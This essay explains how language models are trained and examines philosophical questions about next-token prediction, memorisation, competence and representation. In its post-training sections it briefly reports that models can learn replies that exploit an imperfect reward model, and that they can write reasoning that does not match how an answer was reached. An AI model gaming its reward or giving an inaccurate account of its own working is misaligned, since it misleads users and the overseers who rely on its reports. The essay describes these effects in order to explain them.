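# Language Models and Their Representations: What Philosophy and the Evidence Support

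## How a language model works and how it is trained

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks. Their abilities have grown quickly since GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and philosophers have taken up the old questions of whether anything inside such a network stands for things in the world and whether the network could mean or believe what it writes. Many of the arguments depend on how the network is built and trained, especially what it computes and which outputs its developers rewarded.

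A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network does its task well. Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts of geography into the network.

Commercial developers keep most of their methods secret, as Ladyman and Nefdt complain in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* The most detailed public figures therefore come from open projects, which publish data and code as well as weights. These include Marin, developed at Open Athena; Apertus, led by the Swiss universities ETH Zürich and EPFL with the supercomputing centre CSCS; and Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Their models are weaker than the best commercial ones. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, puts one recent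 Marin model nine to fifteen months behind the best downloadable models of similar size. All developers probably use much the same broad methods, though outsiders cannot check the details.

### From text to scores

The network works on numbers, so a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A list of all whole words would be enormous and would still lack new names, while single letters would make every text very long, so tokenizers use common fragments as a compromise. These fragments don't always match units of meaning. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3 had a single token for 940 but split 941 into "9" and "41", which partly explains why such models struggled with long sums.

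Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. In Marin's largest model, the list has 6,144 entries (Dial 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). Training sets these numbers too, and tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Word2Vec, a system from 2013, consisted of little more than such vectors, yet subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". But a single fixed vector for "bank" cannot distinguish a river bank from a bank that lends money. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, starts with each token's fixed vector and revises it based on the surrounding tokens.

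The revising happens through attention, which moves information from one position in the text to another. For every token the network computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. Ladyman and Nefdt offer a gloss that they admit is too simple: the query is like a question, the key is the form of an answer, and the value is its content. In arithmetic terms, the network multiplies the current token's query by another token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A large total marks a good match. It then turns the totals into positive shares that add up to 1, using the softmax formula explained below, and takes an average of the value vectors weighted by those shares:

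share(i, j) = softmax over j of ( query(i) · key(j) / √d )

output(i) = sum over j of share(i, j) × value(j)

Here i is the current position, j runs over that position and all earlier ones, and d is the number of entries in the query vector, which is 128 in Marin. Later positions are excluded because the network has to predict the tokens there.

In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner, a reader connects "it" with "class". The word "easy" shows which noun "it" refers to, but in a left-to-right model the vector at "it" cannot depend on "easy", because "easy" comes later. Attention can combine the information from these words only at "easy" and later positions, by giving large shares to both "it" and "class".

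A unit that does all this is called an attention head. A layer contains many heads side by side (48 in Marin), and different heads can specialise in different relations, such as the one between a subject and its verb. Engineers vary this design considerably. In three out of four Marin layers, attention reaches back only 2,048 tokens. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, a November 2026 release of five small models, describes networks in which 80 per cent of the layers carry forward a running state instead of using ordinary attention.

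A model also needs a way to account for word order, since "a law book" and "a book law" contain the same words. Many models include an encoding of each token's position in the calculation. Marin does this only in its short-range layers, and Olmicro does not use position encodings.

After attention, each layer has a second part, a network that processes each token's vector separately. In Marin, this part consists of 384 small networks called experts, of which the model selects eight for each token, plus two that are always in use. So only 23 billion of the model's 535 billion weights process any one token.

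Neither part of a layer replaces the token's vector. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the old one:

after attention: x′ = x + attention(x, earlier tokens)

after the second part: x″ = x′ + network(x′)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so what an early layer adds remains available to later ones unless something cancels it. Each of Marin's 48 layers adds to the stream twice, making 96 additions per token. The vectors that the network computes while processing a particular text are called its activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Most experiments on what models represent read or alter activations in the residual stream.

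After the last layer, the network compares the final vector with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary. This produces a score for each possible next token.

### One prediction by hand

Suppose the text so far is "To be or not to", another of Millière and Buckner's examples. A real model scores its whole vocabulary, 131,072 text tokens in the case of Apertus. Let there be only three candidates: "be" with a score of 3, "exist" with 1 and "sleep" with 0. Softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

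P(token i) = exp(score i) / sum over all tokens j of exp(score j)

For the three candidates, the powers of e are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.84 for "be", 0.11 for "exist" and 0.04 for "sleep" (they add up to 0.99 because of rounding). The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change them. Each one-point increase in a token's score relative to another's multiplies its odds against that token by e.

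The network outputs probabilities, and separate software uses them to pick a token. The software can always take the most probable token, or it can draw one at random according to these probabilities, in which case it picks "sleep" about one time in 24. A setting called temperature divides the scores before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "be" rises to 0.98, and at 2 it falls to 0.63. Another common setting excludes the least likely tokens. With a cutoff of 0.95, "sleep" is excluded because the probabilities of "be" and "exist" already add up to more than 0.95. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply ends. With random drawing, the same network can give different answers to the same question.

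In training, the document supplies the next token, so there is no need to draw one. The loss measures how badly the network predicted that token, and is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave it. If the token is "be", the loss is −ln 0.84, or about 0.17, and if it is "sleep", the loss is about 3.17. The loss is zero if the network gave the token a probability of 1.

Gradient descent uses this number to change the weights. First comes the slope of the loss with respect to each score, which tells how fast the loss would rise if the score went up. For softmax the slopes are simple: the token's probability minus 1 for the actual token, and just the probability for the others. Here they are −0.16, 0.11 and 0.04. So the loss will fall if the score of "be" goes up and the other two go down, "exist" more than "sleep". An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards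 through the layers and computes the same kind of slope for every weight. Each weight moves a small step against its slope:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Shifting each score by its full slope would change the scores to 3.16, 0.89 and −0.04, raise the probability of "be" to 0.87, and lower the loss to about 0.13. Real training changes the weights rather than changing the scores directly. It also takes far smaller steps (the peak learning rate for the smaller Apertus model was 0.00011) and uses refined versions of the rule. The procedure doesn't specify what information a given weight should carry, so researchers have to find that out afterwards.

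### Pretraining

Pretraining is this procedure carried out on a huge body of text. Because each prediction depends only on earlier tokens, the network can make its predictions for all positions in a document at once, and the quantity to reduce is the average loss:

loss = −(1/N) × sum over positions t of ln P(token t | tokens before t)

Marin has openly documented the training of a recent model with 535 billion weights. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that the run began in August 2026, with a mixture that included scientific writing, computer code and records of software agents at work. It finished on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens. Each update of the weights used 46.1 million tokens, so the run made roughly 390,000 updates. By contrast, Olmicro's smallest model has 275 million weights, and Ai2 pretrained it in about a day on a single machine with eight processors.

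Developers select and filter the text they use to train a language model. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the Marin team started with 152 open datasets containing 18.7 billion documents and removed 2.3 billion duplicates. The team also removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with the tests it would later use, because correct answers are weak evidence of a model's ability if it saw them in training. Exact matching misses paraphrases and translations. The team then sorted the remaining documents into 200 groups by topic and quality, and ran about a thousand small training experiments to decide how often to draw from each group.

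A related problem is that a network can memorise passages verbatim. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) counters this by leaving a random subset of tokens out of the loss, so that training doesn't reward the network for reproducing a passage word for word.

What pretraining rewards is a high probability for the token that the document actually contains. Truth matters only so far as it helps with that. When the document is a physics textbook the rewarded continuation will mostly be true, and when it is a conspiracy theorist's blog it may well be false. A line of dialogue in a novel earns its reward by suiting the character who speaks it. (Whether an objective of this kind limits what a model can come to do is a matter of dispute.)

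The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Given a question, it may well write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Millière and Buckner call the base model a "hardly useful completion engine".

Developers now end pretraining with a stage of training on selected material, so the usual picture of a base model as purely a product of found text needs some correction. For Olmo 3, this stage covered 100 billion tokens, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for later training. Example conversations made up a small share of Apertus's data at the same stage. Assistant-like behaviour in a recent base model therefore need not have emerged from ordinary web text.

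### Post-training

Feuer defines post-training broadly, as everything developers do to a model after its initial next-token training on the pretraining text. It is short compared with pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining the smaller Olmo 3 model and 45 billion for post-training the whole family, less than one per cent as many. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days needed to train the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model.

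Olmo 3 went through three phases: example conversations, then preferences, then checkable answers. Apertus 1.5 swapped the last two.

**Example conversations.** The first phase, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same next-token loss on different text. Each training document is a conversation, with special markers showing where the user's and the assistant's turns begin and end. Only the assistant's tokens count towards the loss, so the network uses the user's words as context but isn't trained to predict them.

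The text part of the Apertus collection held 3.7 million conversations. About a quarter dealt with mathematics and reasoning, another quarter were multilingual, and a fifth dealt with code and tool use. Other language models wrote many of the replies. As a result, some assistant replies in one borrowed dataset gave the name of a different model, EuroLLM, and Xu and colleagues had other systems rewrite the replies under the Apertus identity. About 250,000 of the examples refer to that identity, mostly in the instructions that precede the conversation. A model's statements about itself thus depend partly on material that developers chose to shape them.

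Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give high probability to the reply in each example. The model becomes helpful if the examples are helpful, but it can learn their errors just as readily. It also learns to write as a consistent character, the assistant. This character is distinct from the network that produces it, which matters when asking which of the two, if either, has beliefs.

**Preference training.** For many requests no single reply is the right one, yet people can say which of two replies they like better. Preference training turns such choices into a number to maximise. The standard approach assumes that each reply y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their rewards:

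P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

This formula is softmax with two candidates. It predicts that judges will choose A about 88 per cent of the time if A's reward exceeds B's by 2, and half the time if the rewards are equal. Developers collect many comparisons and train a second network, the reward model, to assign rewards that make the recorded choices probable. The loss for one comparison is −ln P(preferred reply beats rejected reply), which is again a negative log probability. If A's reward is 2 higher, the loss is 0.13 when the judge chose A and 2.13 when the judge chose B.

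The language model then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much. Without it, the language model tends to learn to produce odd replies that score well only because the reward model is imperfect.

Direct preference optimisation, which both Olmo 3 and Apertus use, skips the separate reward model. It reads a reward off the language model itself:

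implied reward of y = β × ln ( P now(y | x) / P at start(y | x) )

A reply has a high implied reward if it has become more probable since the phase began, and the constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. Putting the expression for this reward into the pairwise formula gives a loss that gradient descent can reduce directly. Each step widens the gap in implied reward between the preferred reply and the rejected one.

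A language model can also act as the judge. For Apertus, Xu and colleagues built a fixed set of about 246,000 pairs of replies. They collected replies from 24 models and had another language model grade them from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each prompt, they labelled the best-graded reply as preferred and the worst-graded as rejected. In a further round, on replies that Apertus generated during training, they used a smaller judge and kept only the helpfulness grade, because they had found that the four grades rose and fell together. The smaller Apertus model went through this second round alone.

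So preference training rewards whatever the judge favours. A true answer is rewarded only if the judge recognises it as true or prefers it for some other reason, and if the judge prefers confident prose, the model will learn to write confidently. On its own, the close correlation between the four Apertus grades could mean that honest replies really are more helpful, or that the judging model does not distinguish honesty from helpfulness very well.

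**Checkable answers.** For some tasks, a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code to see if it works. In reinforcement learning on such tasks, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the checker gives each attempt a reward, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training then makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

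In one set of Apertus experiments, the model made eight attempts at each problem, and the baseline for each attempt was the average reward of the other seven. If two of the eight are correct, a correct attempt has a baseline of 1/7 and its reward is 0.86 above it, while a wrong attempt has a baseline of 2/7 and its reward is 0.29 below it. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model can solve sometimes but not always.

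The main Apertus run used about 349,000 prompts, including 100,000 in mathematics and 80,000 with instructions that a program can check responses against. Code received a reward only if it passed every test.

This phase has helped to produce reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before the answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so written reasoning gives it intermediate results to build on and more computation before it answers. When written reasoning leads to more correct answers, the reward makes the model more likely to produce it. But models usually don't learn it from reinforcement learning alone. Olmo 3 Think and Apertus had both already trained on examples with written reasoning, which in Apertus's case came from other models. Ai2 also released versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from base model to reinforcement learning, so that others can study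 its effect separately. The gain from reasoning can be large, with thinking mode raising the smaller Apertus model's mathematics results by up to 20 points.

In this phase, the reward depends only on whether the final answer passes the check. Training reinforces the working that precedes a passing answer, whether or not that working is sound or matches the computation that led to the result. However, the correctness of an answer here does not depend on anyone's approval or on what some document contains.

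Training can have more than three phases. The smaller Apertus model went through a brief final phase in which a judging model compared Apertus's replies with a published charter of principles and wrote comments on how to improve the replies. Training then made Apertus's replies more like those it would have written if it had been given the comments.

### Images, sound and tools

Language models are no longer trained only on text, as GPT-3 was, though much of the philosophical literature was written with a text-only model in mind. When the earlier, text-only Apertus models were pretrained further to produce version 1.5, images and sound, with their captions and transcripts, made up about 40 per cent of the tokens for the smaller model and 45 per cent for the larger.

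Images and audio enter the model as tokens. A separate program, trained only to reconstruct pixels, turns each square of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 131,072 codes, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. A minute of audio becomes 2,400 tokens. Image and audio tokens have embeddings like any other token and pass through the same layers. The model first learned to predict them as it predicts words, from pictures and recordings with no text attached. It then trained on pictures paired with captions, and from that point only the text counted towards the loss. The finished model takes in pictures and speech but produces only text. Other developers feed images in as continuous vectors instead of codes from a fixed list.

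Tools connect the model to other software. If a user asks about the weather in Bern, the model can write a request in a set format that names a weather service and the city. The surrounding program carries out the request and inserts the result into the text, say "18 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy", and the model continues from there. Apertus learned this from examples, most of them records of calls that had actually been executed. The loss excluded the inserted results, so training rewarded the model for using them, not for guessing what the tool would return.

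## What follows from being trained to predict text

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a guide for mathematicians who use these systems in their work, defines a language model as "a machine that predicts the next token". That is a fair description of the output, but many people also conclude that predicting tokens is all a model can do, and that conclusion needs further argument.

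### The argument from the training objective

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Developers trained the network to predict the next token.
2. A system does only what its training rewarded.
3. So all the network does is predict tokens.
4. Nothing that only predicts tokens can reason or understand.
5. So the network neither reasons nor understands.

"Trained to predict text" is an incomplete description of how any chatbot is trained, because post-training also rewards replies that judges prefer and answers that pass a check. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that this changes what the system is. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds to make it a better toy. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers developed it to drive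 water out of machine parts and have hardly changed it since, so on this view it remains a water displacer. Chatbots resemble Play-Doh, because developers changed the weights to make them better at answering questions.

This argument is about the network's purpose, which doesn't determine how the network produces its answers. A system built to answer medical questions could still answer them from a stored list. The argument also doesn't help with a base model, which by the same standard is still only a next-token predictor.

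The weaker premise is that a system does only what its training rewarded. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, which treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet it produced eyes that see. Similarly, if a document contains "328 × 9/5 + 32 =", a network can predict the next tokens well by calculating the answer or by recalling a stored one, with the same loss either way.

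Grzankowski and colleagues draw their own analogy with the gene's-eye view of evolution, on which selection acts only on genes. Critics of that view pointed out that genes spread through organisms, and that a theory of gene copying leaves out how those organisms interact with the world. Similarly, token prediction explains how a paragraph gets assembled but not why it is a good answer. Suppose one model is trained on baseball questions and another on baking questions. Both predict tokens, so prediction cannot explain why the baseball model is good on 1970s pitchers and bad on whisking eggs. An explanation has to mention what each network learned. This example is more convincing than their formal parallel, in which successful responses gain weight the way fitter variants become more numerous. That parallel fits reinforcement learning, where the model tries out answers, better than pretraining,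 where the document supplies the right token.

Training a model to predict the next token also trains it on longer stretches of text. The losses for a document's tokens add up to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole document, so lowering their total makes the document more probable under the model. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if some program can tell a model's continuations from real ones, the model's next-token loss can be lowered. So even a flaw that shows only over many tokens raises the next-token loss, and training favors removing it.

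One can also say that language models "just" predict the next token without being sceptical about them. Grzankowski and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan as a proponent of the "just next token" view. He calls next-token prediction an engineering fact about these systems, and adds that it is enough for them to solve reasoning problems they have not seen before.

None of this shows that models do reason or understand. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that training directly pushes models to produce plausible or pleasing text, but not to represent the world. To find out whether a network comes to represent the world anyway, as a means to better predictions, we have to examine the trained network. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists as errors both the inference from next-token prediction to "no understanding" and the opposite inference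 from fluent prose to a humanlike mind.

The training objective also remains useful for predicting mistakes. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is itself probable text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It got 51 per cent right when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. The size of the shift also mattered. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, and GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place version but turned the 12-place version into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

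A year later, much of this effect had faded in o1, an early model that OpenAI trained for reasoning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as reliably as from the first letters (99.9 against 100 per cent). Its accuracy on the ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely. Both models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. They do show that training to predict text left traces in both models, and that these traces were weaker in o1.

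### Lookup, memorisation and interpolation

People who say that a model only repeats its training text may mean that it looks up its replies, that it has memorised them, or that it interpolates between familiar cases. Different evidence bears on each claim. People often use the phrase "stochastic parrots" in this context, though it originally expressed a claim about meaning.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses purely by lookup. The machine, now known as Blockhead, stores every possible conversation of a certain length and replies by finding the matching entry. It would pass Turing's test of whether a machine can converse like a person, yet it seems to have no intelligence. Block argued that good conversation is not enough to establish intelligence, because intelligence also depends on how the machine produces its replies.

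A language model cannot be a Blockhead, a lookup table of stored responses, because it is too small. With a vocabulary the size of Apertus's, there are about 10^102 different strings of 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would still be 10^20 strings, far more than the roughly 5 × 10^11 weights in Marin's largest model. A lookup table would also have no output for an input it didn't contain.

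Memorisation is a more modest claim, and models certainly do some of it. How much they can do is measurable. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, start from the fact that a text with probability P under a model can be encoded in about −log₂ P bits. A model holds information about a text if the text takes fewer bits to encode with the model's help. But some of that saving may come from general knowledge: a model that gives the right value for 2^100 may have worked it out. So they compare the model with a reference model that stands for the general pattern in the data:

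memorised bits = bits using the reference model − bits using whichever of the two models does better

To measure capacity, they trained small networks, with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, on random strings of 64 tokens, which have no general pattern to learn. Each token came from a list of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. As they added strings, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per weight. Storing each weight with twice the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

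The figure of 3.6 bits per weight depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2, based on made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 using random labels. Nobody has shown that any of these numbers applies to the largest models. If 3.6 did, Marin's 535 billion weights could hold 1.9 trillion bits, or one bit for every nine tokens of its training text. That is about 240 gigabytes, which is too little to store all of the text but more than enough for famous passages and old exam questions.

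Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text with duplicates removed. The models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, and only then got better at predicting new text. This may be because passages have to share storage once a network is full, which pushes it towards general patterns. With enough training text, the models completed new passages about as often as passages from training, so completing a passage word for word does not prove that a model stored it.

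Another approach is to check whether a model's output appears in its training data. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for OLMo and Pythia, two families of models with public training data, by measuring the share of short word sequences in the output that were not in that data. When the post-trained OLMo model with 7 billion weights wrote lines of poetry, 71 per cent of its five-word sequences were new, compared with 36 per cent for the dataset's reference lines, and the quality scores were nearly equal (0.62 for the model and 0.63 for the reference lines). On problems that called for an unusual use of household objects, 56 per cent of the model's sequences were new, compared with 60 per cent for the reference solutions, but the model's quality score was far lower (0.62 against 0.91).

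Measures of novelty also need to account for quality, because nonsense is usually new. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) gives the example of "n-gram" repeated four times in a row, a sequence absent from the training data the researchers searched. Padmakumar and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge quality, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's (correlations of 0.53 to 0.62). They found that base models scored below the reference texts on a combined measure of novelty and quality, but the models were plainly not copying everything they wrote. New wording is easy to produce, though, since a model could put new names into an old story.

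The last and most serious sceptical claim is that models only interpolate, meaning that they succeed on cases that closely resemble many training examples and fail on cases that do not. A sharp drop in accuracy on problems that are less like the training examples but no harder would support this claim. But "closely resemble" needs to be defined before testing. Otherwise, every success could be taken as proof that the case was close to the training data after all, and no result could count against the claim.

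Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Riddle Riddle* by taking 30 riddles from the internet and changing a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which the three-day stay is enough to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9 per cent on the originals and 50.7 per cent on the altered versions. By contrast, 100 adults scored 50.5 per cent on the originals and 80.5 per cent on the altered versions.

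Memory seems to have played a large part. When given the first 40 per cent of each original riddle, some models reproduced up to 43 per cent of the riddles nearly word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

However, all nine models ran without extended reasoning and had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation, while the people could take as long as they liked. Gemini 3.1 Pro also answered most of the altered riddles correctly. The result therefore applies to models from the first half of 2026 answering almost immediately, and newer models may do better. *GIM* (2026) includes a version of the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, altered to add a weight limit and a dove that provides lift. Four leading models at their highest reasoning settings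 averaged 0.796 out of 1, with partial credit. They did not fail badly, though this is only one puzzle.

Open research problems are a harder test, because no document contains the answer. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, called the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The disproof passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The system cannot have retrieved a stored answer, and anyone who wants to call this interpolation has to say which familiar cases the proof lies between. But a valid proof does not show how the system found it, and a long search through combinations of known techniques could produce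 the same text as a deeper grasp of the subject.

### Competence and performance

A model that gets the altered cowboy riddle wrong may be unable to read the question literally, or it may have the ability and fail to use it. Cognitive scientists describe this difference using Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material but perform badly because of panic.

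A model can pass a test without competence if the questions were in its training data, or if it picks up on a superficial cue that happens to go with the right answer. A network with a huge stored table of sums would get full marks on sums in the table and fail on any others. The obvious remedy is to test models on new items.

A model's failure on a test is just as hard to interpret. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, measuring each ability in a more and a less demanding way. For word prediction, they measured the probability that a model gave to the last word of a passage, both with the passage alone and with the question "What word is most likely to come next" placed before it. The models generally did worse with the question, although they had been trained to predict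 the next word. They also did worse when asked which of two sentences was more grammatical than when the researchers compared the probabilities that the models gave to the sentences.

The gap was larger for smaller models in three of the four abilities tested. The exception was a set of trick problems, such as finding the price of a coat when a chair costs $10 more and the two together cost $13. (The coat costs $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first.) During training, one OLMo model showed its abilities earlier on the less demanding tests. So small models may fail some questions because of the format rather than because they lack the ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the primatologist Frans de Waal's word "anthropodenial" for the habit of dismissing an ability because it does not look recognisably human.

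Too little computation can hide an ability as well. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can refine its internal state for a variable number of steps before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the "___ were too big". With the same weights, the model favoured "jars" after a few steps and "glow sticks" after more.

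This way of explaining failures is easy to abuse, because almost any failure can be blamed on some circumstance. One dispute is over puzzles in which a model must continue a pattern of letters. Models did well with the ordinary alphabet and worse with a scrambled one, and critics concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which those models did badly without tools. That reply works only if counting is separate from reasoning by analogy, and if performance recovers when the model doesn't have to count. People solving the scrambled version also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet.

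In some cases researchers have found the hidden ability by looking inside the network. Millière and Rathkopf cite work on small transformers trained to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. Such a network first memorised the training examples and then formed a general method for the sums. Even after the method had formed, the network's scores on new sums stayed low until further training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with it.

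## When an internal state counts as a representation

Small transformers have learned to add numbers on a clock by placing each number at a point on a circle, and most researchers would readily say that these networks represent numbers. In machine learning, "representation" means only an internal encoding of data that a network can work with. Philosophers usually mean a state with content, which is about something and can therefore be wrong about it. It is easy to establish a claim in the machine learning sense and then draw conclusions that require the philosophical one.

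### What different fields mean by the word

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept the engineering sense of "representation". In an image classifier, early layers may respond to edges and later layers to parts of objects, and calling these responses representations helps explain how the classifier works. They object to inferring from this that models have captured the structure of reality, because that claim needs an account of what the states are about.

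*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels at which philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation". At the most permissive level, a state represents anything it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. At the middle level, the information must also matter to the system's goals or come in a format that later processing could easily read. The retina's output contains enough information to identify an object, but not in such a format, because the brain has to do a lot more work to extract it. At the strictest level, the system must actually use the information. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, since different research projects need different ones.

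The most permissive level cannot explain mistakes, though. Suppose someone puts on glasses that flip the image left to right, and reaches to the left for a cup that is on the right. A natural explanation is that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is. But the flipped image contains exactly as much information about the cup's position as a normal one, so a loss of information can't explain the mistake.

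### Why correlation alone fails

Fred Dretske gave the classic definition of carrying information, which Goldstein and Levinstein summarise. A state S carries the information that p if p is certain given S, so long as certain background conditions hold:

P(p | S) = 1

Smoke carries the information that there is a fire if, under the given conditions, there is never smoke without fire. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that information in this sense is always true, while a representation may not be. If representing something only meant carrying information about it at that moment, nobody could misrepresent anything.

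Under a weaker definition, S only has to make p more probable, so S can occur when p is false. But this doesn't determine which of the many things that correlate with S is the one S is about. Suppose a frog has a neural state that makes it snap, and that flies usually cause this state but a bee occasionally does. The state correlates even better with the presence of a fly or a bee than with the presence of a fly. If "fly or bee" is its content, the frog was right both times, and we can't say, as we would like to, that it mistook the bee for a fly. Any error can be explained away like this by adding its cause to the content.

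Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren also take a related problem from Fodor, which is that a chain of causes leads to any perceptual state. When someone sees a dog, their brain state correlates with the dog, the light it reflects and the image on the retina, so correlation alone does not determine which of these the state represents.

Also requiring that the system use the state is of limited help, because the frog snaps at flies and bees in the same way. Fodor's own solution was to ask which correlation depends on the other. A mule painted with stripes can make someone think of a zebra, but only because zebras cause that thought. Zebras would still cause it if nobody ever painted a mule, so the thought is about zebras. This works less well for the frog. If its state responds to anything small, dark and moving, then flies and bees both cause it for that reason,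 and neither correlation depends on the other.

### Theories of what fixes content

Teleosemantic theories start from a state's function, which is the effect that explains why the system has the state. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating flies even when there is no fly, which is how these theories allow a representation to be wrong.

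Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander disagree about which cases are errors. Millikan looks at the parts of the system that use the state. Snapping at a moving object fed a frog's ancestors only when the object was food, so on her account the state that triggers snapping represents food, and a frog that swallows a lead pellet has misrepresented it. Neander looks at what the state has the function of responding to. She argues that the corresponding state in toads represents small, dark, moving objects, because toads that responded to such objects caught more flies. On her account, a toad that swallows a pellet represented it correctly but was unlucky. Both agree on the biology, which suggests that facts about selection don't settle what a state represents unless we also decide which part of the process matters.

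Dretske's later view also relies on history. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, a state represents what it carried information about while the system was learning to use it. If the state occurs without its object after the learning period, it misrepresents. But if a few bees turned up during the learning period, the state never carried the information that a fly was present, and the disjunction problem returns.

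Structural theories start from resemblance. The distances between dots on a map mirror the distances between towns, and perhaps internal states likewise represent a domain when the relations among them mirror the relations in that domain. But such resemblances are very common. For example, twelve evenly spaced points on a circle match the hours on a clock, the months of the year and the notes of the chromatic scale equally well.

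Nicholas Shea therefore adds that the system must exploit the correspondence, meaning that its success at a task must depend on it. A map left in a drawer corresponds to the city, but nobody uses it to find their way. The clock-addition network does exploit its circle, because it gets the sums right only if moving around the circle matches adding numbers. Shea's requirement rules out many unused correspondences, but it does not by itself settle whether the circle represents hours or months, because the same arithmetic works for both. Settling that also requires looking at the task the network learned.

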